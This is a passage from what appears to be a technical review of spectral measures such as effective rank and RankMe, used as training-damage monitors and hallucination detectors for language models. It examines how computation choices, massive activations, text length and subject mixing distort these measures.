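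Two healthy runs are too few to set reliable thresholds for ten tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, Wang aimed for at most 0.5% in each test. But with two runs, a test's observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One simulation combined 12 independent measures, using thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration runs. The combined monitor still gave a false alarm on 98.5% of new healthy runs.

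After seeing the results, Wang tried measuring each run's change from its own starting checkpoint. This reduced false alarms, but two of the three healthy runs still triggered them, at 140 and 240 steps. It also removed the spectral monitor's one lead over the loss alarm.

The direction of the change may still help to identify what went wrong, but the diagnosis would depend on when in training it was measured. Centred RankMe rose early with repeated examples and usually fell early with the other two types of training. In the mathematics runs, however, it later reversed and ended above its starting value.

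Average cosine similarity was the only measure that moved consistently. It fell in every type of training that Wang compared with healthy runs. In image models, collapse makes vectors more similar, so this measure, too, changed in the opposite direction. Similarity also fell when the model trained on one type of question and suffered almost no damage, and it gave no earlier warning than the loss.

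All of Wang's results come from one small model and three seeds, and the large rise in rank comes from a single kind of damage. The results show that damage doesn't always lower rank, but not how often it raises rank in larger models. Wang measured damage by loss and did not check whether the model's answers were true.

### From damaged models to single answers

False answers from a working model may not change the rank in the same direction as damage to a model does. Wang changed the model and kept the texts the same, whereas a hallucination detector compares different texts or answers on a single model.

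The rank over many texts can rise while the rank of each text stays the same. Suppose a healthy model gives the tokens in each of two texts the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each text has an effective rank of 1, and so do both texts together. If damage changes the second text's vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1), each text still has an effective rank of 1, but the combined rank is now 2. The model-level monitor would register a large change that a detector applied to one text at a time would miss.

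Even if damage does raise the rank of single answers, it may raise it for right and wrong answers alike. In this made-up example, wrong answers have a lower effective rank than right ones in both models:

| | Right answers | Their average rank | Wrong answers | Their average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 90 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Damaged model | 30 | 14 | 70 | 12 |
| Both together | 120 | 10.3 | 80 | 11.4 |

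When the answers from both models are combined, the wrong answers have a higher average rank than the correct ones, because most wrong answers come from the damaged model, which has higher rank overall. A detector based on this result would treat high rank as a sign of error, but within each model the wrong answers have the lower average rank.

One experiment could answer both questions. Researchers could take healthy and damaged checkpoints that share a starting point, as in Wang's second experiment, and ask each the same factual questions. For each checkpoint, they would measure effective rank over a fixed set of texts, within each answer, and across several sampled answers to each question. They would also run every checkpoint on the matched true and false texts suggested earlier for the conflict argument, so that differences in what the models wrote could not explain the result.

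The key step would be to compute the AUROC separately within each checkpoint, after using different healthy runs to choose the direction, meaning whether high or low rank counts as a sign of error. If high rank marks false answers in general, false answers should have higher rank than true ones in every checkpoint. If it marks only certain kinds of damage, the average rank would shift between checkpoints while the AUROC within each stayed near 0.5. Including damage from both repeated examples and a high learning rate would show whether the direction for single answers reverses when the direction for the whole model does.

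## How computation choices change the number

The same model reading the same texts can have an effective rank of 1 or of more than 800. Wang computed several versions of the measure at two layers of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, both with unscaled token vectors and with every vector scaled to the same length.

| Token vectors | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | RankMe | Centred RankMe | Variance in the leading direction |
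|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, as produced | 1.06 | 120 | 121 | 99.5% |
| Layer 14, equal length | 309 | 718 | 782 | 5.8% |
| Last layer, as produced | 193 | 771 | 823 | 13.4% |
| Last layer, equal length | 192 | 765 | 818 | 13.1% |

Scaling can change which layer appears more varied. Before scaling, effective rank computed from eigenvalues is far lower at layer 14 than at the last layer, but after scaling it is far higher. RankMe is lower at layer 14 both before and after scaling.

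### Massive activations

The value of 1.06 is due to massive activations, which arise in the feed-forward part of an early layer. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest values through Llama and Qwen models, where one or two early feed-forward parts add huge values to a few coordinates. The middle layers typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the huge values persist until a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

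Massive activations occur mainly on the first token of a text and on delimiters such as full stops. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed them when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that the feed-forward part strongly amplifies.

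Sun and colleagues explain the amplification by assuming that the feed-forward part's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. The output then grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that this assumption roughly held in only one of six models, and they instead trace the effect to a single input coordinate. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. When they fed in random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at coordinate 0 or 1742.

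In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting vector's direction in Qwen3-4B stayed nearly the same across inputs and through the following layers. The direction that dominates the spectrum is therefore nearly constant for that model, whatever the text.

One very long vector is enough to force a low effective rank. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for the uncentred matrix of one text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest squared singular value then satisfies

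$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors align with the first. The proof is short. The largest squared singular value is the most that the squared components of all the vectors can add up to along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. The first direction then accounts for at least 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues can't exceed 1.11, however varied the other 99 vectors are. If all 100 vectors are perpendicular, the effective rank computed from singular values is about 20, and scaling the vectors to equal length raises both versions to 100.

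Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by removing the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the beginning-of-sequence token in LLaMA3 8B. Matrix entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 through the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02.

First tokens can dominate the variance even across many texts. Wang's 256 texts gave about 31,000 token vectors, only 0.8% of which came from first tokens. If those first-token vectors all pointed the same way and were roughly 150 times as long as the rest, they would still account for 99.5% of the variance.

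Scaling removes this effect, but it also discards all differences in length, including any that might matter. The flattened cloud used earlier, (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), becomes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its effective rank rises from 1.38 to 2, although the directions of the four points haven't changed. A fault that only made some tokens' vectors longer would not affect the scaled measure. Leaving the first token out of the matrix would keep the other lengths, but delimiters could still have massive activations.

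Scaling changed almost nothing at the last layer in Wang's audit. He took that layer's vectors after the model's final normalisation step, which already gives them similar lengths.

The size of massive activations also depends on how a model was designed and trained. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 10.1. A version with an extra normalisation step after each part of a layer had a largest activation of 520 and a perplexity of 9.8. Training the standard design without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and perplexity to 10.4. So two models that predict text about equally well could have very different effective ranks at a middle layer if the vectors are not scaled.

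### Centring

Without centring, the average vector acts as an extra direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}H^\top H = C + \bar h\,\bar h^\top ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance and $\bar h$ is the average vector. Uncentred RankMe can therefore change because the cloud changes shape or because its average moves.

When Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B with too high a learning rate, centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, but the uncentred version rose for two of them. These are the changes from the shared healthy checkpoint:

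| Seed | Centred RankMe | Uncentred RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.7 | +14.4 |
| 1 | −6.7 | +10.5 |
| 2 | −16.4 | −1.5 |

A shrinking average vector probably explains the difference. For vectors scaled to length one, the squared length of the average is almost exactly their average cosine similarity, which fell in this type of training. For example, the centred vectors might have singular values of 2 and 2, with the average adding a third value of 6 in a perpendicular direction. If the centred values become 3 and 1 and the average's value falls to 2, the centred effective rank drops from 2 to 1.75. The uncentred effective rank rises from 2.59 to 2.75 because the average no longer dominates.

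Centring by subtracting each coordinate's average across inputs also removes one possible direction, so ten centred vectors span at most nine dimensions. "Centring" can also mean subtracting each input's average across coordinates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes the two operations, which generally give different dimensions. Effective rank from a covariance matrix uses the first, while EigenScore uses the second.

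### The number of vectors

Effective rank and participation ratio usually come out too low when there are few vectors. The size of this bias is easiest to derive for the participation ratio. If $N$ vectors $h_i$ all have length one, then before centring

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(h_i \cdot h_j)^2 .$$

The sum includes $N$ pairings of a vector with itself, and each contributes 1. Now suppose the vectors are isotropic noise, meaning they are independent and equally likely to point in any direction in $d$ dimensions. Two different vectors then have an average squared dot product of $1/d$, so

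$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{dN}{d+N} .$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 98 with 100 tokens and about 191 with 200 tokens. The true value is 4,096 in both cases, and getting within 10% of it would take about 37,000 tokens.

The bias is much smaller for strongly structured data. If the vectors come from a distribution with a true participation ratio $D$, then $1/D$ replaces $1/d$ in the first formula. For $D = 10$, the estimate is about 9.2 with 100 vectors and 9.6 with 200. Pairs of different vectors have large dot products when $D$ is small, so the self-pairings matter less.

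Even with $D = 10$, ten sampled answers are too few. Ten vectors give an effective rank of about 5.3 and five give 3.6, so a threshold set with ten samples can't be reused with five.

Dividing by the largest possible value doesn't fix this. For the structured data above, dividing by the number of vectors gives 0.092 with 100 vectors and 0.048 with 200, so the correction creates a new dependence on length. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 410M random prompts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. Spectral entropy grew with prompt length, and they report that it still grew after normalisation, though more slowly.

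*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* improves the correction for the participation ratio by leaving out terms that pair a vector with itself. Centring introduces further overlaps between vectors, so the full estimator averages over sets of up to four different vectors. It can also correct for unrecorded coordinates, which is useful for brain recordings but unnecessary for language models, where every coordinate is available. Earlier corrections handled only a shortage of inputs and made stronger assumptions about the data.

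The researchers tested the estimator on last-token vectors from Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was far too low, although its overall pattern across layers was right. The corrected value changed much less with the number of sentences.

This correction assumes independent vectors, which is reasonable for separate sentences but not for neighbouring tokens in one text. It also applies only to the participation ratio, not to effective rank. A simpler safeguard for both measures, though it doesn't remove the bias, is to use the same number of vectors in every matrix. Otherwise, unequal text lengths can lead to false detections of hallucination.

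### Where to measure

The pattern across layers depends on which vectors go into the matrix. When they all come from one text, entropy usually falls in the middle layers because the first token's vector becomes very long. In the Llama 3 experiment, which used the last tokens of different sentences, dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. A low value in the middle layers is therefore normal for a matrix built from a single text but unusual for one built from last tokens.

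The number also depends on where within a layer the vectors are taken. Most studies use the vector that passes from one layer to the next. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, instead measured spectral entropy and participation ratio inside the feed-forward part, which expands each vector, usually to about four times as many coordinates, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and shrinks the result back. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models of 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured the expanded vectors before and after that function.

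Both measures usually rose after the activation function. For example, the points (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1) lie on a line, so their participation ratio is 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the points into (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). These no longer lie on a line, and their participation ratio is 1.6.

The size of the increase depends on the model's design and training. In GPT-2 models without normalisation layers, ReLU raised the participation ratio 20 to 300 times in the first two layers, while GELU, a smoother function, hardly changed the spectrum in the early layers. The increase also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. With AdamW, a common choice, the participation ratio in the early layers was low before the activation function and rose greatly after it. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it started higher and rose less.

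Across training checkpoints, higher entropy and participation ratio inside the feed-forward part went with lower validation loss, with correlations of −0.97 or stronger before the nonlinear function. Li and colleagues found the opposite for last-token vectors at the final layer, where higher RankMe went with lower accuracy. Both results partly reflect trends over training, but they show that whether a high value is a good sign may depend on where it is measured. Even inside the feed-forward part, a higher value wasn't always better. One way of constraining the weights raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a perplexity of 3.12, worse than the 3.00 from another method with a ratio of about 200.

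Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, looked for a rule for choosing the best layer for detecting errors. They trained a probe on one vector per answer at each layer, then compared the layers chosen by different rules. Each rule followed from a hypothesis about why middle layers work well. For example, if middle layers hold richer information, the layer with the highest RankMe should be best. If they compress information, the layer with the lowest curvature should be best, where curvature measures how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns.

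None of these first rules worked reliably. The researchers then tried intrinsic dimension, a local measure like Ruscio and Thompson's, but estimated it from only the two nearest neighbours of each point. The second neighbour is typically about 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only about 1.04 times as far in 20 dimensions, where most neighbours are at similar distances.

Intrinsic dimension often peaked in the middle layers, then reached a higher peak near the output. Choosing the highest peak worked poorly. A better rule was to choose the first peak unless the dimension soon started rising again and exceeded that peak within the next seven layers. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets.

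| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Lowest validation loss of the probe | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Largest relative gradient | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |

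The first-peak rule has the best average on both models, but on Llama it barely beats validation loss, 0.7253 to 0.7250. Its lead is larger on summaries with Mistral, where it averages 0.771 and the next-best rule averages 0.741. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one wording.

The rule uses intrinsic dimension only to pick a layer, and the trained probe detects the errors, so these results don't show that high dimension signals an error. RankMe's weak results show that the layer with the highest effective rank is often a poor place to look for errors.

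The choice of token also affected detection. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself, so the last token could come from irrelevant text. Using the last token of the first sentence instead improved detection, especially for Llama. The intrinsic dimension at the chosen layers barely changed, so it didn't reflect this improvement.

### What a paper needs to report

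To reproduce a published value, another researcher needs the following details:

- **The formula.** A name or a citation isn't enough. Skean, Arefin and colleagues describe their entropy as equivalent to RankMe, but it uses eigenvalues instead of singular values.
- **Scaling and centring, in order.** Wang scales each token's vector first and then centres. Doing it the other way round generally gives a different result.
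- **The vectors.** This means the texts, the number of vectors in each matrix, and whether they include the prompt, the opening marker and the padding that makes texts equally long. Wang uses every token except padding.
- **The layer and the exact place within it.** Numbering varies between papers. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B start in block 4 according to Sun and colleagues, who count attention and feed-forward parts separately. Mao and colleagues place them in the second block, which is the same location.
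- **How the researchers chose the layer.** If they used labelled answers, they should say whether those answers were also in the test.
- **Numerical details.** These include any constant added to the spectrum and the precision of the arithmetic. Wang's model produces 16-bit activations, but he accumulates the covariance in 64-bit arithmetic.

Reporting the value for random noise with the same number of vectors and coordinates would also help readers. For 100 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, noise would give a participation ratio of 98, so a measured value of 90 is below the noise value even though it may look high.

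## Whether the measures track errors or the kind of text

Even when researchers settle every detail of the computation, two sets of texts can differ in effective rank for reasons unrelated to truth. False texts may be longer than true ones, cover different subjects or use a different style. A detector can then do well on a benchmark by recognising the kind of text, but fail on errors in other kinds of text.

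Yeats and colleagues wrote their test texts from a template, so we can work out exactly how the good texts differ from the bad ones.

### Five faults in one template

The template covers questions with numerical answers: 400 on multiplying numbers from 40 to 59, 70 on the dates of historical events and 80 on how often a word appears in a list. Every response repeats the question before answering it. In an example from a talk by Yeats and colleagues, the response to "What is 20 x 30?" is "The answer to 'What is 20 x 30?' is 600."

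The five faults listed earlier each come in three degrees of severity:

- **Incorrectness** changes the number. The largest errors are 100 to 999 in arithmetic, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.
- **Under-confidence** inserts "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the number.
- **Irrelevance** replaces the question in the prompt, in the severest case with one from another subject.
- **Incoherence** gives the response two, three or four times, with wrong numbers each time except the last.
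- **Incompleteness** ends the response after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed these texts without generating anything. Yeats and colleagues computed matrix entropy, the Hidden Score (a log-determinant) and the Attention Score at each of 32 layers, and reported the highest AUROC for each test. Effective rank would have the same AUROCs as matrix entropy if it were computed from eigenvalues.

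Yeats and colleagues consider the resulting activations a reasonable substitute for those of a model that hallucinates by itself, but this is doubtful. A model usually writes a wrong number because it assigns that number a high probability, while many of the supplied errors are numbers it would never have written. The supplied errors may therefore be easier to detect than the model's own.

For the largest factual errors, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 in arithmetic, 0.56 in history and 0.53 in counting. The counting figure is the best of 32 layers, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The Hidden Score reached 0.92, 0.69 and 0.53 on the same three subjects.

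The table shows results for all five faults, at their most severe, on a mixture of the three subjects. The last column gives the estimated AUROC of a detector that only counts words and treats longer texts as worse.

| Fault | Matrix entropy | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Not" inserted | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
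| Question from another subject | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Response repeated with conflicting numbers | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Response cut short | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The scores respond to the last two faults in opposite directions. Flagging texts with high matrix entropy would catch all the incoherent ones and miss most of the incomplete ones, and flagging texts with a high Hidden Score would do the reverse. The highest value across layers is 0.39, so cutting a response tended to lower its entropy at every layer.

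The row for "not" is weak evidence about hesitation, because the word also appears in confident statements such as "The answer is not 2438", which is false when 2438 is correct.

### How much length explains

Yeats and colleagues made incoherent texts by repeating the response and incomplete texts by cutting it, so the incoherent texts are long and the incomplete ones are short. In the arithmetic template, a multiplication question has 5 words and the response, which quotes the question, has 10, so every correct text has 15 words. A text with four copies of the response has 45 words, and one with the response cut to 70% has 12.

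In arithmetic, a word counter would therefore have an AUROC of 1.00 for incoherence and 0.00 for incompleteness. Matrix entropy scored 0.99 and 0.00.

The mixed data contain 75 arithmetic, 70 history and 80 counting questions. A correct counting text has between 29 and 47 words, depending on the length of the list. The estimates in the table assume that every history question has 12 words, like the published one about the Battle of Saratoga, which gives a correct history text 29 words. The estimates would shift by a few hundredths if the history questions varied in length. Under this assumption, a repeated arithmetic text has more words than any correct text except some of the longest counting ones, so word count reaches 0.98 for repeated texts. For cut texts, word count gives 0.32 because a shortened counting or history text is still longer than a complete arithmetic one.

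Word count therefore reproduces nearly all of matrix entropy's success on incoherence and most of its failure on incompleteness. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that entropy was responding to length. Two other findings support that explanation. First, the best layer for detecting incoherence in the mixed data was the second of 32, which is very early for a model to have compared two statements and found a contradiction. Second, Skean and colleagues replaced random tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia prompts with copies of one token from the same prompt, and entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M fell even though the length stayed the same. So repetition by itself lowers entropy, and the extra text probably raised it for Yeats and colleagues.

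The Hidden Score changes in the opposite direction, which fits its sensitivity to near-duplicates, described earlier. Because each response quotes its question, even a correct text contains most of its words twice, and cutting the response removes some of these near-duplicates. The Attention Score would fall in longer texts for a simpler reason. Each token has more earlier tokens to attend to, which tends to leave less attention for itself.

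The same quoting may explain the results for irrelevance, where word count doesn't help. A correct text contains the same question twice, while an irrelevant one contains two different questions, so its vectors vary more. A detector could pick up this difference without measuring whether the response is relevant.

Length can't explain the results for wrong numbers, because replacing one number with another doesn't change the word count. The AUROC of 0.92 in arithmetic is therefore the experiment's best evidence that matrix entropy responds to errors.

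### Why mixing subjects hides errors

Matrix entropy fell from 0.92 on arithmetic to 0.56 on the mixed data, although the errors were of the same kind. Yeats and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between subjects, which are much larger than the differences between right and wrong answers, and a short calculation supports this explanation.

If each subject has its own range of scores and the ranges don't overlap, the result of comparing a wrong text on one subject with a correct text on another depends only on which subject scores higher. The wrong text wins when it comes from the higher-scoring subject and loses when it comes from the other, so these comparisons average 0.5. With $w_i$ as the share of texts from subject $i$ and $A_i$ as the AUROC within that subject, the mixed AUROC is

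$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \sum_i w_i^2 A_i + \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i w_i^2\Big).$$

For 75, 70 and 80 texts, the squared shares sum to about 0.33, so two-thirds of the comparisons are between subjects. Putting in 0.92, 0.56 and 0.53 gives 0.56, exactly what Yeats and colleagues measured. The Hidden Score's values give 0.57, which also matches. (The match is approximate in principle, because the best layer differs between subjects.)

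Under these conditions, even a detector that was perfect within each subject would reach only 0.67 on the mixture. A low AUROC on mixed data can therefore hide a real signal. Conversely, if most of the false texts in a benchmark come from a high-scoring subject, the mixed AUROC will be high even when the score can't separate true texts from false ones within any subject.

The best layer also depends on the subject. In arithmetic, factual errors showed up most clearly in the last two layers for all three scores, but in history the largest errors showed up most clearly in the middle of the network. A user who chose a layer by testing arithmetic questions would therefore choose the wrong one for detecting incorrect dates.

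### Comparing an answer with altered versions

To remove the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered versions of itself:

1. Find the tokens that contain the answer.
2. Make six copies of the text, changing the number by −5, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +5.
3. Run all seven versions through the model and compute the same score for each.
4. Subtract the average score of the altered versions from the original's score, and divide by their standard deviation.

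In symbols, if $f$ is the original's score and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the six others, the new score is

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}.$$

Suppose the right answer to a multiplication has an entropy of 2.0, and the altered answers have entropies of 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.3. The right answer's normalised score is about −2.4. If every value for a counting question is higher by 1, its right answer also scores about −2.4, even though its entropy of 3.0 is higher than that of any of the wrong multiplications. A wrong multiplication with an entropy of 2.2 scores about +0.3 when compared with the other six answers. Only the right answers therefore score far below their alternatives.

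For the smallest factual errors on mixed data, normalisation raised matrix entropy's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.96. The Hidden Score also reached 0.96, and the Attention Score reached 0.89.

Aligning the three subjects can't account for all of this gain. Matrix entropy's AUROCs for the smallest errors were only 0.82, 0.54 and 0.52 within the subjects, so alignment alone should have given about 0.63. The rest of the gain must come from removing differences between questions on the same subject, such as the length of the list in a counting question. The original scores evidently responded consistently to errors, but these differences hid the response.

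The test was also easier than it looks, because the altered versions of a wrong answer often included the right one. When the answer to a counting question is off by 1, the versions at −1 and +1 always include the correct count. The altered versions also include the right answer for 60% of the smallest errors in history and a third of those in arithmetic. Across the mixed set, the figure is about 65%. This can't be the whole explanation, since the normalised Hidden Score also separated larger errors well, and larger arithmetic errors are too far off for the altered versions to include the right answer.

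Each step is harder outside the template. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer, and say that the alterations must suit the subject. A number can be altered by adding 1, but for "Who wrote *Dracula*?" someone has to choose other authors, and the result may depend on whether they are plausible contemporaries or random names. Some questions have several right answers, so an altered version may also be true. A paragraph with ten claims needs alternatives for each one. Testing six alternatives also takes seven passes through the model, which removes much of the advantage over sampling ten answers.

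The repaired score also may no longer measure geometry alone. All seven versions share the same vectors until the number appears, so the differences in entropy come only from the few tokens of the number and whatever follows it. The procedure uses the spectrum to test whether the model processes this number differently from neighbouring numbers.

A simpler and more direct test would be to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the seven numbers. Those probabilities are computed from the vectors just before each part of the number, so they differ from the change in entropy, but both may depend on the same learned information. Yeats and colleagues compare the normalised scores only with the original ones. Without the probabilities as a baseline, the 0.96 shows that the model can distinguish these answers, but not that the spectrum is a particularly good way to detect this. If a model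 strongly favours a wrong answer, that answer may also stand out from its neighbours just as a right one does.

### Length in ordinary answers

In natural text, wrong answers can be longer than correct ones, which makes it harder to separate length from error. *The Illusion of Progress* found this for short questions, and suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent and that early mistakes lead to more mistakes.

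Its researchers also computed effective rank from the final-layer activations and compared it with the number of tokens in a single answer. Effective rank had a correlation of 0.76 with answer length for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Mistral-7B. These are the AUROCs with labels from a model judge, averaged over three question sets:

| Model and prompt | Effective rank | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.638 | 0.643 |
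| Llama, five examples | 0.678 | 0.671 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.611 | 0.644 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.697 | 0.693 |

Effective rank never outperformed token count by more than 0.007. Effective rank rose with length and wrong answers tended to be longer, so high values probably indicated errors in this experiment, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

A link between length and error doesn't affect every detector equally. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined a dataset in which the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 among the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 among the longest fifth. The uncertainty scores it tested showed no recurring dependence on length. Each score therefore needs its own check, and the correlations above suggest that effective rank is one of the scores more sensitive to length.

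Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that the D-Score may partly reflect differences in length and complexity between the texts in a dataset, and they leave testing this to future work. They say that deployed versions may need separate calibration for different lengths.

### Genre, difficulty and style

Even texts of similar length differ in how many directions their vectors fill. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) measured a local dimension for the token vectors of about 170,000 texts, based on how the distances between neighbouring points shrink as more points are included. Like effective rank, this dimension describes how varied a text's vectors are, but it can differ a lot from such linear measures.

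With Gemma-2-2B, scientific texts had average dimensions of about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and opinion, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same with two other models. A detector that treated high dimension as a warning sign would therefore rate a short story as less reliable than a medical abstract, regardless of the factual accuracy of either.

The dimension also varies with the difficulty of the text. Pedashenko and colleagues compared elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of 189 texts, and the average dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones. That difference is as large as the one between scientific writing and fiction.

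The researchers also had a language model rewrite 40 human texts to be more personal, with concrete characters and more detail, which raised the average dimension from 8.0 to 9.6. Rewriting in various formal styles had no consistent effect. Shuffling the inner letters of every word raised the median dimension from 8.7 to 11.2 with Gemma but hardly changed it with RoBERTa, an older model.

Looping text had an extremely low dimension and disconnected fragments had an extremely high one, so flagging extreme values in either direction could catch broken output. But the dimension estimate is unstable for texts under 150 tokens, which Pedashenko and colleagues excluded, and most answers to factual questions are shorter than that.

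Length can also create a false link between two measures. The dimension of a text correlated with how badly the model predicted it, but the correlation nearly vanished when Pedashenko and colleagues controlled for length.

A question's subject can also make entropy seem to track errors. Skean and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to law, and found that subjects with higher middle-layer entropy tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). But law questions, for instance, could be both wordier and harder than others, so this doesn't mean that high entropy marks the wrong answers within a subject.

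Skean and colleagues found that entropy in the middle layers fell into two separate groups for a set of medical prompts. They checked prompt length, medical complexity and overlap with the training data, but none of these explained the split. Controlling for the obvious properties of a text may therefore not be enough.

A broader test suggests that some signal remains across kinds of text. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) applied eight measures, including effective rank, to text from eight models, using six other models to read the text. The paper describes the measures' contribution to telling texts apart as real but modest.

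### Separating error from text type

The most direct control is to swap answers between questions. For example, the Battle of Saratoga took place in 1777 and the siege of Yorktown in 1781. Exchanging the two years gives two false statements with the same questions, numbers and lengths as the true ones, so unusual numbers or long questions cannot explain a difference in scores. Researchers should compare each false statement only with the true one about the same event, and report how often the false one has the higher score. This cancels out differences between subjects without any normalisation.

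Each of the other faults needs its own control. For incoherence, the comparison text should state the correct answer as many times as the incoherent text states conflicting ones. For incompleteness, the comparison text should be a complete response with as many tokens as the truncated one. For irrelevance, responses shouldn't quote the question, because quoting it makes a correct text contain the same words twice.

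Natural answers can rarely be matched exactly, but researchers can report the AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for its detector, the Latent Critic. When the texts were divided into quarters by length, the AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on the difference between short and long texts. The longest quarter, however, ran from 174 to 853 characters, so length could still matter within it. Among the longest tenth, the AUROC was 0.865, but with only 31 texts the uncertainty was large. Narrower groups would be a stricter test, and every table of results should include token count as a separate detector.

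Finally, researchers need to choose the layer, threshold and direction on some subjects and test them on others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that leading detectors owed much of their performance on RAGTruth, one of the D-Score's two test sets, to a spurious correlation in the data. When this correlation was controlled for, the detectors did no better than simple trained probes. All the methods tested performed close to random on data unlike what they had been tuned for.

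## Confident errors and comparison with simpler detectors

If a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the samples have no spread, so a detector that treats spread as a warning sign rates the answer as safe. Chen and colleagues added feature clipping to EigenScore to counter this, but it helped very little.

The arguments about spread within a single text have the same gap. Suppose a model has learned the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains. A text that repeats the claim agrees with what the model learned, so the conflict argument predicts no extra directions, while a text that corrects the claim conflicts with it and could get the higher score. The noise argument doesn't help either, because a misconception that is common in the training data should produce activations as structured as those for a common fact.

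*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) gives some support for this. It divides hallucinations into those that come from misleading associations and those with no basis in what the model has learned. Hidden activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while activations for the second kind formed separate clusters.

### How confident errors cap the AUROC

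Suppose 100 correct answers all have an effective rank of 1. Of 100 wrong answers, 50 vary between samples and have a higher effective rank, while 50 repeat exactly and also have an effective rank of 1. The detector separates the varying errors perfectly from the correct answers but can't distinguish the repeated errors from them. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

In practice, some correct answers vary too. Let $c$ be the share of errors that are confident, meaning that all samples agree, and $g$ the share of correct answers that are. A confident error ties with the confident correct answers and loses to the others, so

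$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le (1-c) + c\,\frac{g}{2}.$$

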